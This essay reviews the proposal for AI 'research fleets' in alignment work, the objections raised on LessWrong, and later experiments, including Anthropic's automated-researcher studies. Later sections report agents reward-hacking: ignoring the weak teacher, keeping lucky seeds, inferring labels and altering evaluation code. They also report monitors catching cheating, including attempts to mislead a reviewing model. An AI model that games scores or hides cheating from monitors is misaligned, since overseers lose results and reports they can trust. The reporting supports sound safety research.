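# Building AI Research Fleets: Goldhaber and Hoogland's proposal for automated science

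## The essay's argument: many coordinated agents instead of one AI scientist

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. Researchers have begun to give agents parts of their work, such as writing software, running experiments and searching the literature. This particularly interests people who work on AI safety. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, has few trained people, and its subject keeps changing. If agents could do much of the work, progress would depend less on how many people the field can recruit and more on how much computing power it can buy.

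On 12 January 2025, Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland published *Building AI Research Fleets* on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. They argued that the AI safety field had expected research to be automated but had prepared for only part of that change. In their view, the field had pictured an "AI scientist", a single system that replaces a human researcher, and had asked how to align it. Goldhaber and Hoogland expected a "research fleet", many AI agents working on research together under human direction, and thought that building institutions able to run one was a separate problem.

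Hoogland was then executive director of Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to alignment. He described the job in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He later helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that invests heavily in automated research. Goldhaber directed FAR.Labs from mid-2023 to early 2025, according to his FAR.AI profile. FAR.Labs is a Berkeley coworking space for AI safety, which its parent organisation introduced in *What's New at FAR.AI*. Their experience running a research group and a workplace shared by several groups shows in the essay, which is about organising people and software and has almost nothing on how to train a model.

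### The automated alignment researcher

The expectation that Goldhaber and Hoogland were arguing against was fairly recent. In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed what he called a minimum viable product for alignment, an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the research that would align its successors. He thought this would be easier than solving the whole problem by hand. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and computers could supply labour in bulk. Judging an idea is also often easier than coming up with one, so people could ask a model for a hundred or a million proposals and keep the best.

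The following year, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue this idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on a vast scale to align systems much smarter than people. On a quick reading, the plan seems to be to copy one AI researcher many times.

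In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike agreed that automation would take over one type of task after another across everybody's job, instead of replacing one employee after another. He wanted 99 or 99.9 per cent of tasks automated, since the share left to people limits the gain. If people still do 1 per cent of the work, and the machines' share takes them no time, each person's output can rise at most a hundredfold; if they do 0.1 per cent, the limit is a thousandfold. He imagined small, self-contained assignments, such as writing the code for an experiment or looking at results and suggesting a next step, that some general recipe would join together. He also expected far more output than anyone could look at.

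Goldhaber and Hoogland put that interview in their reading list, so they presumably knew that Leike, the best-known advocate of the automated researcher, had already dropped the one-for-one picture. They differ from him more in their concerns. Leike asked chiefly whether people could trust AI systems not to lie or try to take over once the systems did more than people could inspect, while Goldhaber and Hoogland asked how to arrange an organisation around them even if the systems behave well.

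### Why better models would not be enough

Goldhaber and Hoogland write that new technologies are rarely straightforward substitutes for what came before. Industrialists broke the craftsman's job into specialised, repeatable steps along an assembly line instead of building mechanical craftsmen. Besides building faster traders, trading firms divided the trader's job among bots, engineers, quants (the mathematicians who design trading strategies) and other specialists. A new technology's strengths and weaknesses seldom match those of the worker whose job it enters, so people have to change the work to get the benefit. They think this holds even if AI systems eventually surpass people at everything, because the role of "researcher" will change a great deal before then.

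If the gains depend on reorganising the work, institutions have to do this themselves, even with a better model. Factories needed new management techniques, quality control and worker training to make assembly lines effective. Trading firms needed risk management, compliance systems and an engineering culture. Goldhaber and Hoogland say there is now an "institutional overhang", meaning that AI capabilities are ahead of organisations' ability to use them and to work around their weaknesses. They predict that research institutions that do not reinvent themselves will fall behind.

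Goldhaber and Hoogland believed that the companies training the largest models had already started to reorganise around agents. They cite engineers who work across several projects, standard workflows for fast experiments, shared infrastructure teams and job titles that a university department does not have. They also take Google DeepMind's recent Nobel prize as a hint of more to come. This is the weakest part of the argument, because every arrangement on the list is a way of organising people. The list shows that the companies had left the academic model behind, which may well make it easier for them to absorb agents, but it doesn't show that they had reorganised around agents by January 2025. Goldhaber and Hoogland then argue that safety groups, their own community, must adapt and accelerate to "stay relevant", and they give practical advice on how to begin.

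### The laboratory they imagine

*Building AI Research Fleets* envisions a laboratory in which each AI agent has a specialised role. Some prove theorems, review literature or generate hypotheses; others run experiments, analyse results and write them up; a few develop new techniques or paradigms. AI project leads pursue the research objectives independently, sending updates to the human researcher and asking for guidance. Researchers now write a careful prompt and wait for the reply, but in a fleet "the prompter will become the prompted". Everyone would become a middle manager or, more ambitiously, the director of their own research institution.

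Most of a fleet's activity would produce nothing useful, by design. Goldhaber and Hoogland picture thousands of AI instances testing slight variations of one approach, with almost all of them failing, and hundreds more redundantly processing the same text in a shared chat. They compare this to Ford's assembly lines, which overproduced standard parts, to the half-empty containers of Malcom McLean, the trucking entrepreneur who pioneered container shipping in the 1950s, and to early cloud computing, which wasted countless calculations. The excess gave each industry flexibility and scale, and they expect it to do the same for research.

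The proposal depends on several assumptions that the essay does not argue for. One is that research divides into specialised tasks, so that one agent can pick up where another leaves off. Reviewing a literature and running a specified experiment are probably tasks of this kind. Conceiving a new paradigm is harder to treat as one step in a sequence, because it changes which literature is relevant and which experiments are worth running. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had raised a milder version of this objection with Leike, saying that even deciding what to do after one set of results seems to require having the whole project in mind. Leike answered that one can put the broader goals into the prompt, which may work for goals that somebody can write down.

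Computation has to be affordable too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent $3,000 of model usage, plus processor time, for a six-day project. A thousand such projects would cost $3 million before processor time, which is more than most safety groups can pay, though a large company could. Slight variations on a single approach would each cost much less.

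People must also remain useful as directors during the transition, and Goldhaber and Hoogland do not estimate how long it will last. An organisation that learns to manage fleets gains a great deal if the transition lasts many years, but if it lasts a few months, the lessons may be out of date before the organisation benefits from them. Directors' attention is scarce in either case. A researcher who answers fifty project leads in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each.

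The argument depends most on the assumption that somebody can easily recognise good results. Suppose that each of a thousand independent attempts has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which is worthwhile if each attempt takes little effort. Now suppose that the person or system sorting the results catches every success but also lets through 5 per cent of the failures. On average, about fifty failures then reach the director along with one success. Running more attempts doesn't change that ratio; only better attempts or a better check will improve it. Leike had at least stated the premise that judging is easier than generating, which Goldhaber and Hoogland need as much as he did. They warn against AI slop, meaning plausible but poor output, and hope that organisations will learn quality control, but they don't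 explain how to inspect a finding.

### What happened when factories bought electric motors

Goldhaber and Hoogland ask for more historical case studies but mostly supply reading lists rather than case studies of their own. The electrification of American factories, which they leave out, supports their institutional claim better than any case they mention. The economist Paul David made it famous in a 1990 article, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1900, about two decades after Edison opened his first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories. They did not pass half until about 1920, and the large gains in productivity came only after that.

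*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers switched from steam engines to electric motors in stages. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. The first manufacturers to buy electric motors replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. In textile mills, a single large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they put a motor on every machine, an arrangement known as unit drive, which let them place the machines in the order of the work.

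The layout mattered far more than the energy savings, since Devine puts energy at between 0.5 and 3 per cent of production costs. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that nationally, manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David also stressed in 1990 that the new approach could spread only as factory architects and electrical engineers worked out the details for each kind of plant, which is close to what Goldhaber and Hoogland mean by building institutions.

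The failure to reorganise explains only part of the forty-year lag. Owners also waited partly because it did not pay to scrap water- and steam-powered plants that still worked. David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, and that the favourable investment climate of the 1920s let firms build new factories. Real industrial wages were also 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before, following the end of mass immigration from Europe, and this changed how firms hired and kept workers.

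A research group ought to adjust faster than a factory did, because it has no steam plant to write off and can change its workflow without constructing a new building. But its changes may not stay useful for as long. A factory building designed for unit drive was useful for years, while a group that organises itself around the weaknesses of this year's models may be solving a problem that next year's models do not have.

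### Findings that nobody can gauge

Errors and waste are easier to see in manufacturing, trading and shipping than in much research, where a wrong finding can look exactly like a right one. An inspector can measure a part against a gauge, and a trade closes at a profit or a loss. When a half-empty container delivers its cargo, the shipper still knows what the unused space cost.

Some research does have a clear measure of success, such as a benchmark score, the speed of a training run or a proof that a computer can check. The comparison with factories works well there, and a thousand failures cost only money. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of small language models. Other research relies on peer review, which they note is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two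 separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, one paper per agent, and asked the original authors to grade the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the human authors', then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model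 budget unspent.

Recognition was only part of the trouble in these runs. The agents consulted AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. A second model in different software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The experiment also did not test a fleet with a human director, who might have stepped in when the agents lowered their aims. But such a director would have needed something like the knowledge of the graders, who had spent months on the same questions.

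Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who co-wrote that paper, have since made a broader case. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster, whether through computer simulation or by reforming the regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats electricity as a precedent for AI.

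The newer piece announces a research organisation and sets out its worldview, so it states the position more than it tests it. It also concerns what society does with a capability once it exists. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" in research between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This complicates the idea of an institutional overhang, which exists only if AI has abilities that organisations are failing to use. The agents in the two trials had such ability in engineering but showed little in judging whether they had answered the question, and reorganising the laboratory would not by itself have given them that judgement.

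## What the essay advised, and what its readers objected to

Goldhaber and Hoogland wanted safety groups to start automating at once whatever parts of research the tools of January 2025 could already handle. *Building AI Research Fleets* advises individual researchers, organisations and the AI safety field as a whole. Readers on LessWrong mostly liked the aim, but several disputed the assumptions behind it. Neither author seems to have answered them in the thread, so the best replies come from other people and from later work.

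### Advice for researchers, organisations and the field

Goldhaber and Hoogland advise researchers to spend time every week automating something, and to err on the side of automating too much. They argue that some research tasks could already be automated, and that the practice builds a habit of looking for places where a person and an AI could do more together. They also recommend trying many tools, from coding assistants such as Copilot and Cursor to search tools such as Perplexity and Elicit, because models differ in style and people get a feel for the differences only by working with them a lot. A playful approach, they say, makes researchers less likely to dismiss a tool too soon. Because much AI output was bad and possibly harmful, they also tell readers to keep sharpening their taste on human writing from before 2023.

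Goldhaber and Hoogland advise organisations to keep good, current documentation, because a language model helps most when it has plenty of context. A new colleague can ask why a dataset has two versions, but a model may have only what somebody wrote down. For the same reason, they suggest moving all of a group's code into one repository, called a monorepo, and its notes into "single sprawling google docs". They also want each group to make experimenting with agents an explicit goal and to put one person in charge of automation, probably someone on the infrastructure team. They advise against using AI blindly, but think groups should tolerate early mistakes, because dealing with bad code teaches an organisation how to control quality.

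Goldhaber and Hoogland recommend that the field collect historical cases, including interviews with people who worked through earlier waves of automation. They expect many different ways of organising automated research, too many for one team to try, so they say groups should share the results of their experiments. Small trusted groups and meetings could help separate evidence from hype, though they should also learn from organisations outside AI safety. Goldhaber and Hoogland also want people to write more visions of what a research fleet could be, even "sci-fi" ones, to help the field choose a direction.

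Later evidence supports the essay's advice on documentation. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a planning note for an alignment research team, David Africa (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its remaining obstacles to too little context and too few tools, and that its staff rely on shared documents and tooling. The account is second-hand, but it describes the problem Goldhaber and Hoogland predicted occurring at a company with far more engineers than any safety nonprofit.

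### Working forwards from existing workflows

Goldhaber and Hoogland offer a vision and ask for more of them, but they also tell readers to work forwards from their existing workflows, not backwards from an ideal, and warn that too much theorising is a risk. The two pieces of advice can coexist if visions set a rough direction and daily work determines the next step. However, the essay's main claim is that the gains come from rearranging the work, and people who improve a workflow one piece at a time tend to keep its arrangement, as factory owners did when they first bought electric motors.

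Still, manufacturers moved to unit drive in stages, and a small group that reorganises around an imagined fleet could waste a year if the models turn out differently. Documentation and weekly experiments take little effort and are useful in most scenarios. The essay lacks a way to tell when small improvements are no longer worthwhile and a group should redesign the whole process.

*Automating AI safety*, a guide from July 2025, took an incremental approach. It grew out of a project at SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, and consists of tasks that one team could finish in one week to three months. The guide quoted the monorepo advice and disagreed with it, arguing that merging repositories may help a model somewhat but destroys a way of organising code that is useful to both people and models. It proposed leaving the code where it is and generating a single large file from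 it for the agent to read. However, a complete file can be enormous, and a heavily compressed one may omit what the agent needs.

Their coding agents made small errors with popular software such as PyTorch, like passing an argument that some versions lack, but misunderstood the basic structure of specialised packages for studying the insides of models. The agents also repeated their mistakes because they remembered nothing between sessions. So the team had an agent write a guide to each package by reading the documentation, attempting realistic tasks, recording what it misunderstood and trying other methods. A fresh agent then got only the guide and a task, which exposed whatever the guide left out.

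The most lasting suggestion may be the sandbox, a ready-made experimental setup in which an agent can change only certain files. The team found that agents sometimes altered the evaluation code without being told to. An agent trying to fix an ordinary error, such as data in the wrong shape, could change what the evaluation measured and make the score falsely high or low. Locking the evaluation files prevents such edits, whether or not the agent means to distort the score. Newer models may need the package guides less, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 completed all their engineering without help. Locking the evaluation files is still useful, because an agent that is better at fixing errors can also change an evaluation in ways that are harder to notice.

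The guide also reaches a conclusion about scheduling that Goldhaber and Hoogland do not. If agents will soon speed up a large engineering project, a group may do better to write the plan now and do the work later. In the team's example, a group could spend six months finishing ten small projects and then two months finishing the big one, instead of seven months on the big one alone.

### Is "fleet" the right word?

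One commenter worried that the terms "automating alignment research" and "fleet" would commit people to a particular design before anyone knew which would work. The commenter argued that trading firms use some software to replace people and some to help them, and that it would be odd to call all of it "automating financial trading". The commenter expected safety research to use an eccentric mixture of tools, with scripts for particular experiments, perhaps some agent-like systems for continuous oversight, and a few systems that replace researchers.

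The July guide supports this commenter, since nearly everything in it is a file, an index, a test or a script. A defender of the essay could answer that its trading example includes engineers and other specialists alongside the bots, so "fleet" need not mean agents alone. But the laboratory Goldhaber and Hoogland imagine runs on agents, which is one design among several. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a 2025 post by a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes more carefully between automating a pipeline, where the steps are already settled, and automating research.

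Peter McCluskey's comment was about another metaphor, the "drop-in remote worker". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI companies would build systems that could join a firm much as a new remote employee does, learning its procedures, messaging colleagues and completing projects over weeks. He thought such a worker would be far easier to adopt than earlier models because firms would not have to rearrange anything. If he is right, much of the institutional overhang will disappear once the models are good enough.

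McCluskey feared that this picture would lead AI companies to make their systems more agentic (more inclined to pursue goals on their own) than is wise. He preferred a model from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and people could combine them without building one system with broad, lasting goals. But McCluskey also found that he collaborated better when he treated an AI as close to an equal, so he wanted people to be able to switch between the two views.

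A second reader added that the mistake begins with the job description. Companies create roles for people and then look for an AI to fill them, when they could ask what need each role was meeting. Goldhaber and Hoogland make a similar point about craftsmen and assembly lines. Their specialised agents also look rather like Drexler's services, but their project leads do not, because a system that decides what to try next and when to consult its director needs some independence. McCluskey's warning applies mainly to these project leads. Locking the evaluation file is a small example of how a group can limit an agent's freedom while still using it.

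### Aligning the whole group

Jonas Hallgren agreed that research fleets would matter and concluded that people would have to align the fleet as a whole, not only each agent in it. If one agent accidentally changes an evaluation and two hundred others build on the inflated score, the fleet delivers a false result that appears well supported. Checking each agent's intentions would miss the error, because no agent has lied or pursued a forbidden goal.

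Hallgren proposed studying such problems with agent-based models, simulations in which many simple actors follow rules and the researcher watches what emerges. A group would describe its fleet in a configuration file, and software would turn that description into a simulation for testing oversight and coordination before the real agents ran. But a simulation reproduces only the errors its designer has built into it. Simple actors would not have altered an evaluation while repairing a data error unless the designer had anticipated it. Hallgren recognised much of this, saying that running such systems is often the best way to predict their problems. A safety group would probably learn more from a small real fleet working on a problem with a known answer.

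### Copying capabilities research, and paying for it

Another reader expected the safety community to learn most of what it needed from people automating other research, including work on making AI more capable. That seems right for general tools such as job schedulers. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gave a reason why other methods might not carry over. Capabilities researchers can ultimately judge their work by objective measures such as revenue, and can usually recover from a failure and try again. Alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, so it may be harder to automate however much effort people put in.

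Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who works on automated safety research, disputes the usual pessimism about it, arguing in comments on LessWrong that its published results are already stronger than those for automated capabilities research. Much safety research needs less computing power, so agents can make more attempts on the same budget. His examples are an automated search for better attacks on language models and work on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgements. A computer can score the results of both. Anthropic similarly describes benchmarked failures, such as deception and jailbreaks, as a natural place to test automation, and contrasts them with tasks where flawed human judgement could let errors through. Safety groups can therefore borrow a good deal for research that a computer can score, but will have to work out much of the rest themselves.

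The reader who recommended copying also thought that safety groups should gain some experience of their own and build the infrastructure, and that the main obstacle was the field's limited capacity to make grants. Later evidence supports at least the point about capacity. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from the funder Coefficient Giving, says that most of the available capital is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so the funder had a reason to stress the shortage, but an organisation with money to give has little to gain by inventing one. Some groups did receive large sums, including Resolution, which received $160 million in 2026.

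Money doesn't remove the other practical obstacles. Carlsmith's essay lists scarce data, tedious integration work and too little time among the reasons automated alignment could fail even if the models are trustworthy. The July guide quotes an optimistic estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagined one year of work at three times the normal speed and another at ten times. He thought the field might lose half the benefit to delays, safety requirements and the difficulty of speeding up this kind of research, leaving about six extra years' worth of progress. This is a good reason to prepare early, even for people who expect much better models soon.

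### Can tests written by people keep out slop?

The last suggestion in the thread was to let people write the specifications and tests while models write the code. This is based on test-driven development, in which programmers write a test that fails, write the simplest code that passes it, then tidy the code while checking that it still passes. Seeing the test fail first confirms that it can detect a missing feature.

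The commenter asked whether anyone had tried this, and developers have since done so. *Fragments* (2026), a post on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, quotes a developer who built a production system of nearly 13,000 lines with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The developer credits the method with keeping the work "sustainable rather than chaotic". He made the agent follow the test-first cycle with him for most features, so his experience supports writing tests first more than it supports a strict division in which humans write the tests and the AI writes the code.

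*AI generated tests as ceremony* (2026) argues, however, that tests written by a model keep the outward form of the scientific method but lose their value as an application of it. A test is informative when it states beforehand what the code should do and could show that the code is wrong. If a model misreads the request and then writes both the code and the test, both can contain the same misreading. *TDD inside the agent loop*, also on Fowler's site, says that one purpose of writing tests first is to avoid such tautological tests. It also reports Ivett Ördög's theory that models have learned mostly from finished functions and have seen few examples of the step-by-step process.

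A research group can borrow some of this. For example, it could train a model with a known flaw and check whether its agents find it. But someone has to be able to write down the correct answer to a test in advance. Africa gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Most of the research there is defining the concept precisely enough to build an evaluation and be confident that it tests the right thing.

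### Taste and execution

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given feedback on a draft of the essay, thought the models already had much of the judgement that research needs. He often ended a working day by giving a model his current paper and asking for related work, useful techniques and ways to extend the research. The replies were usually enthusiastic and superficially interesting, but useless. In November 2024, however, Claude Sonnet 3.5 described a far-reaching future for theoretical computer science that Murfet recognised as the vision behind the paper, although he had not put it in the file. He thought none of his graduate students on the project had seen it as clearly. He believed the models had a broad feel for ideas, which he called "vibe surfing", and that their ability to execute had yet to catch up.

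The story is striking, but the result depended partly on Murfet's own taste. He could pick this answer out from many useless ones because he had already had the idea. A director who had not would have had to find the one excellent proposal in a long series of confident ones.

By March 2026 Africa had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It expected AI to take over almost all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months, because such work is easy to check, gives fast feedback and resembles a lot of training data. It identified the bottleneck as turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. It predicted that using AI as a sparring partner might double productivity in formalisation, with no larger jump within eighteen months. Three of the five research agendas under review had, by their own account, not yet found the right precise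 questions. Africa concedes that quantitative evidence on formalisation is scarce, and that taste might come from reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly.

If Africa is right, the essay's picture of every researcher as the director of an institution needs changing. Easier execution makes good direction more valuable without making more people good at it. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying for people to implement experiments and invest instead in senior researchers with good judgement and in tools for them.

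Evidence from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mostly supports Africa's view. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The leading models in October averaged 65 per cent. Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work,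 which is a bad sign for any fleet that relies on its agents to review one another.

Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and they are not alignment research. Cirstea cites three papers on how well models generate research ideas and predict experimental results, and judges that even year-old models have roughly the same taste in machine learning as a PhD student at a top institution. But a student at that level still has a supervisor, and neither generating an idea nor predicting a result shows whether the experiment would answer the question. In the discussion of *Tell your favorite AI to implement everything that looks doable*, one user reports having to explain repeatedly that an experiment the model proposed would not prove the point.

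Much of the disagreement goes away if "taste" is treated as two abilities, proposing a good direction and recognizing that it is good. Murfet saw a model propose a good direction, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could also propose good directions but could not judge them. A fleet can make up for bad proposals by generating more proposals, but someone still has to choose which ones to pursue.

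### Reading a hundred reports

In 2026 a researcher began building fab, an interface meant to help one person understand the work of many agents running in parallel. That person writes a "research contract" that specifies the question and leaves room for different approaches. Each agent returns its results, code, logs and a report in a common format, and the interface is supposed to help the reader decide what to believe. The developer kept people as the final judges and considers their attention the main constraint. Anyone with the budget can start a hundred research agents, but alignment has perhaps thirty highly productive researchers, and few of them want to spend their week reading the reports.

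The developer also found that most agents take similar routes under different names, and that if they search the literature they settle on the same three to five papers. Even an agent that starts from an unusual idea may return to the usual one after exploring it briefly. This weakens the essay's defence of waste. The 63 per cent chance that a thousand long shots yield at least one success holds only if the attempts are independent. If the thousand agents follow only ten distinct routes, and those on the same route succeed or fail together, the director still has to read a thousand reports, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 1 per cent.

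The developer has considered having agents debate one another so that the reader can see which point their conclusions depend on. That would save time when the point is easy to judge, but otherwise checking an agent's work could take as long as doing it. The few trials so far used only three agents each. The developer called the results "just okay", and talking to the agents directly still worked better.

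## Anthropic's teams of automated alignment researchers

The closest tests of a research fleet so far are two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In each, a team of agents worked on an alignment problem by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing the results. Anthropic did not design either experiment to test Goldhaber and Hoogland's essay, and the main teams had nine and five agents, not thousands. But the researchers compared several ways of running a team, including fixed or free workflows and shared or separate starting points, so their results are relevant to much of what the essay predicts.

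### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this problem: a weak model labels the training data, and a stronger one learns from those labels, mistakes included. Researchers measure how far the student outgrows its teacher by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

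PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a PGR of 0.23 means that the student scores 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it scores 79.4 per cent.

In the April experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Their co-author Jan Leike had earlier led OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher. The student had to judge which of two chat responses was better. Both models were small, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, so a training run took less than two hours. Each agent had its own workspace and could post findings to a shared forum, upload code and submit predictions to a server that returned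 a PGR. The agents had no direct access to the correct labels.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent new methods while the humans were tuning old ones, and because two people cannot work 800 hours in a week. The extra hours were cheap, though, at about $22 each.

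The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and the strong model was much weaker on code.

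Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production", but one trial of one idea is weak evidence for that. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect the gain was small because their way of reading the production model's preferences was too crude. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on, which fits the mixed results on code.

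The agents also engaged in reward hacking, raising the score in ways that defeated its purpose. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, or inferred some of the correct labels from changes in the score. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

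### Ten faults and 1,601 attempts

In the August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten well-known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each fault, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

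Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall. The best method for each fault closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap.

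These methods transferred better than those from April. Chen and colleagues tested the leading method for each of the ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it beat the untrained model every time. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the fault in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. Using several benchmarks probably helped. When a team worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is reading, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but widened the gap by 12 per cent on one related benchmark and closed only 2 per cent of it on another.

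The effect on the models' other abilities is less clear. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". But in the full report, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method passed because each drop was within its margin of error, but the check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, and a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance. In a retitled version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

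The agents also outscored people. Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the humans wrote their proposals without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise after every result, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

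After each run, AI monitors searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had re-run an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others had imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. The figure covers only the cheating that the monitors caught. Anthropic is confident in it because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but later models may not.

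Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is a large share for so little data, but the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index compiled by Epoch AI. The 65 per cent figure also came from the same kind of Petri audit whose scores Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, with no independent test like the one in the main experiment. It covers ten faults, and a released model's training has to deal with many more.

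### Less like an assembly line

The nine April agents all had the same tools and the same job, and each carried its ideas from proposal to analysis, whereas Goldhaber and Hoogland imagined agents with specialised niches. Akhbari (2026) compares ten such systems in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* and says this one's distinctive choices are how the agents communicate and where they start, not differences between the agents.

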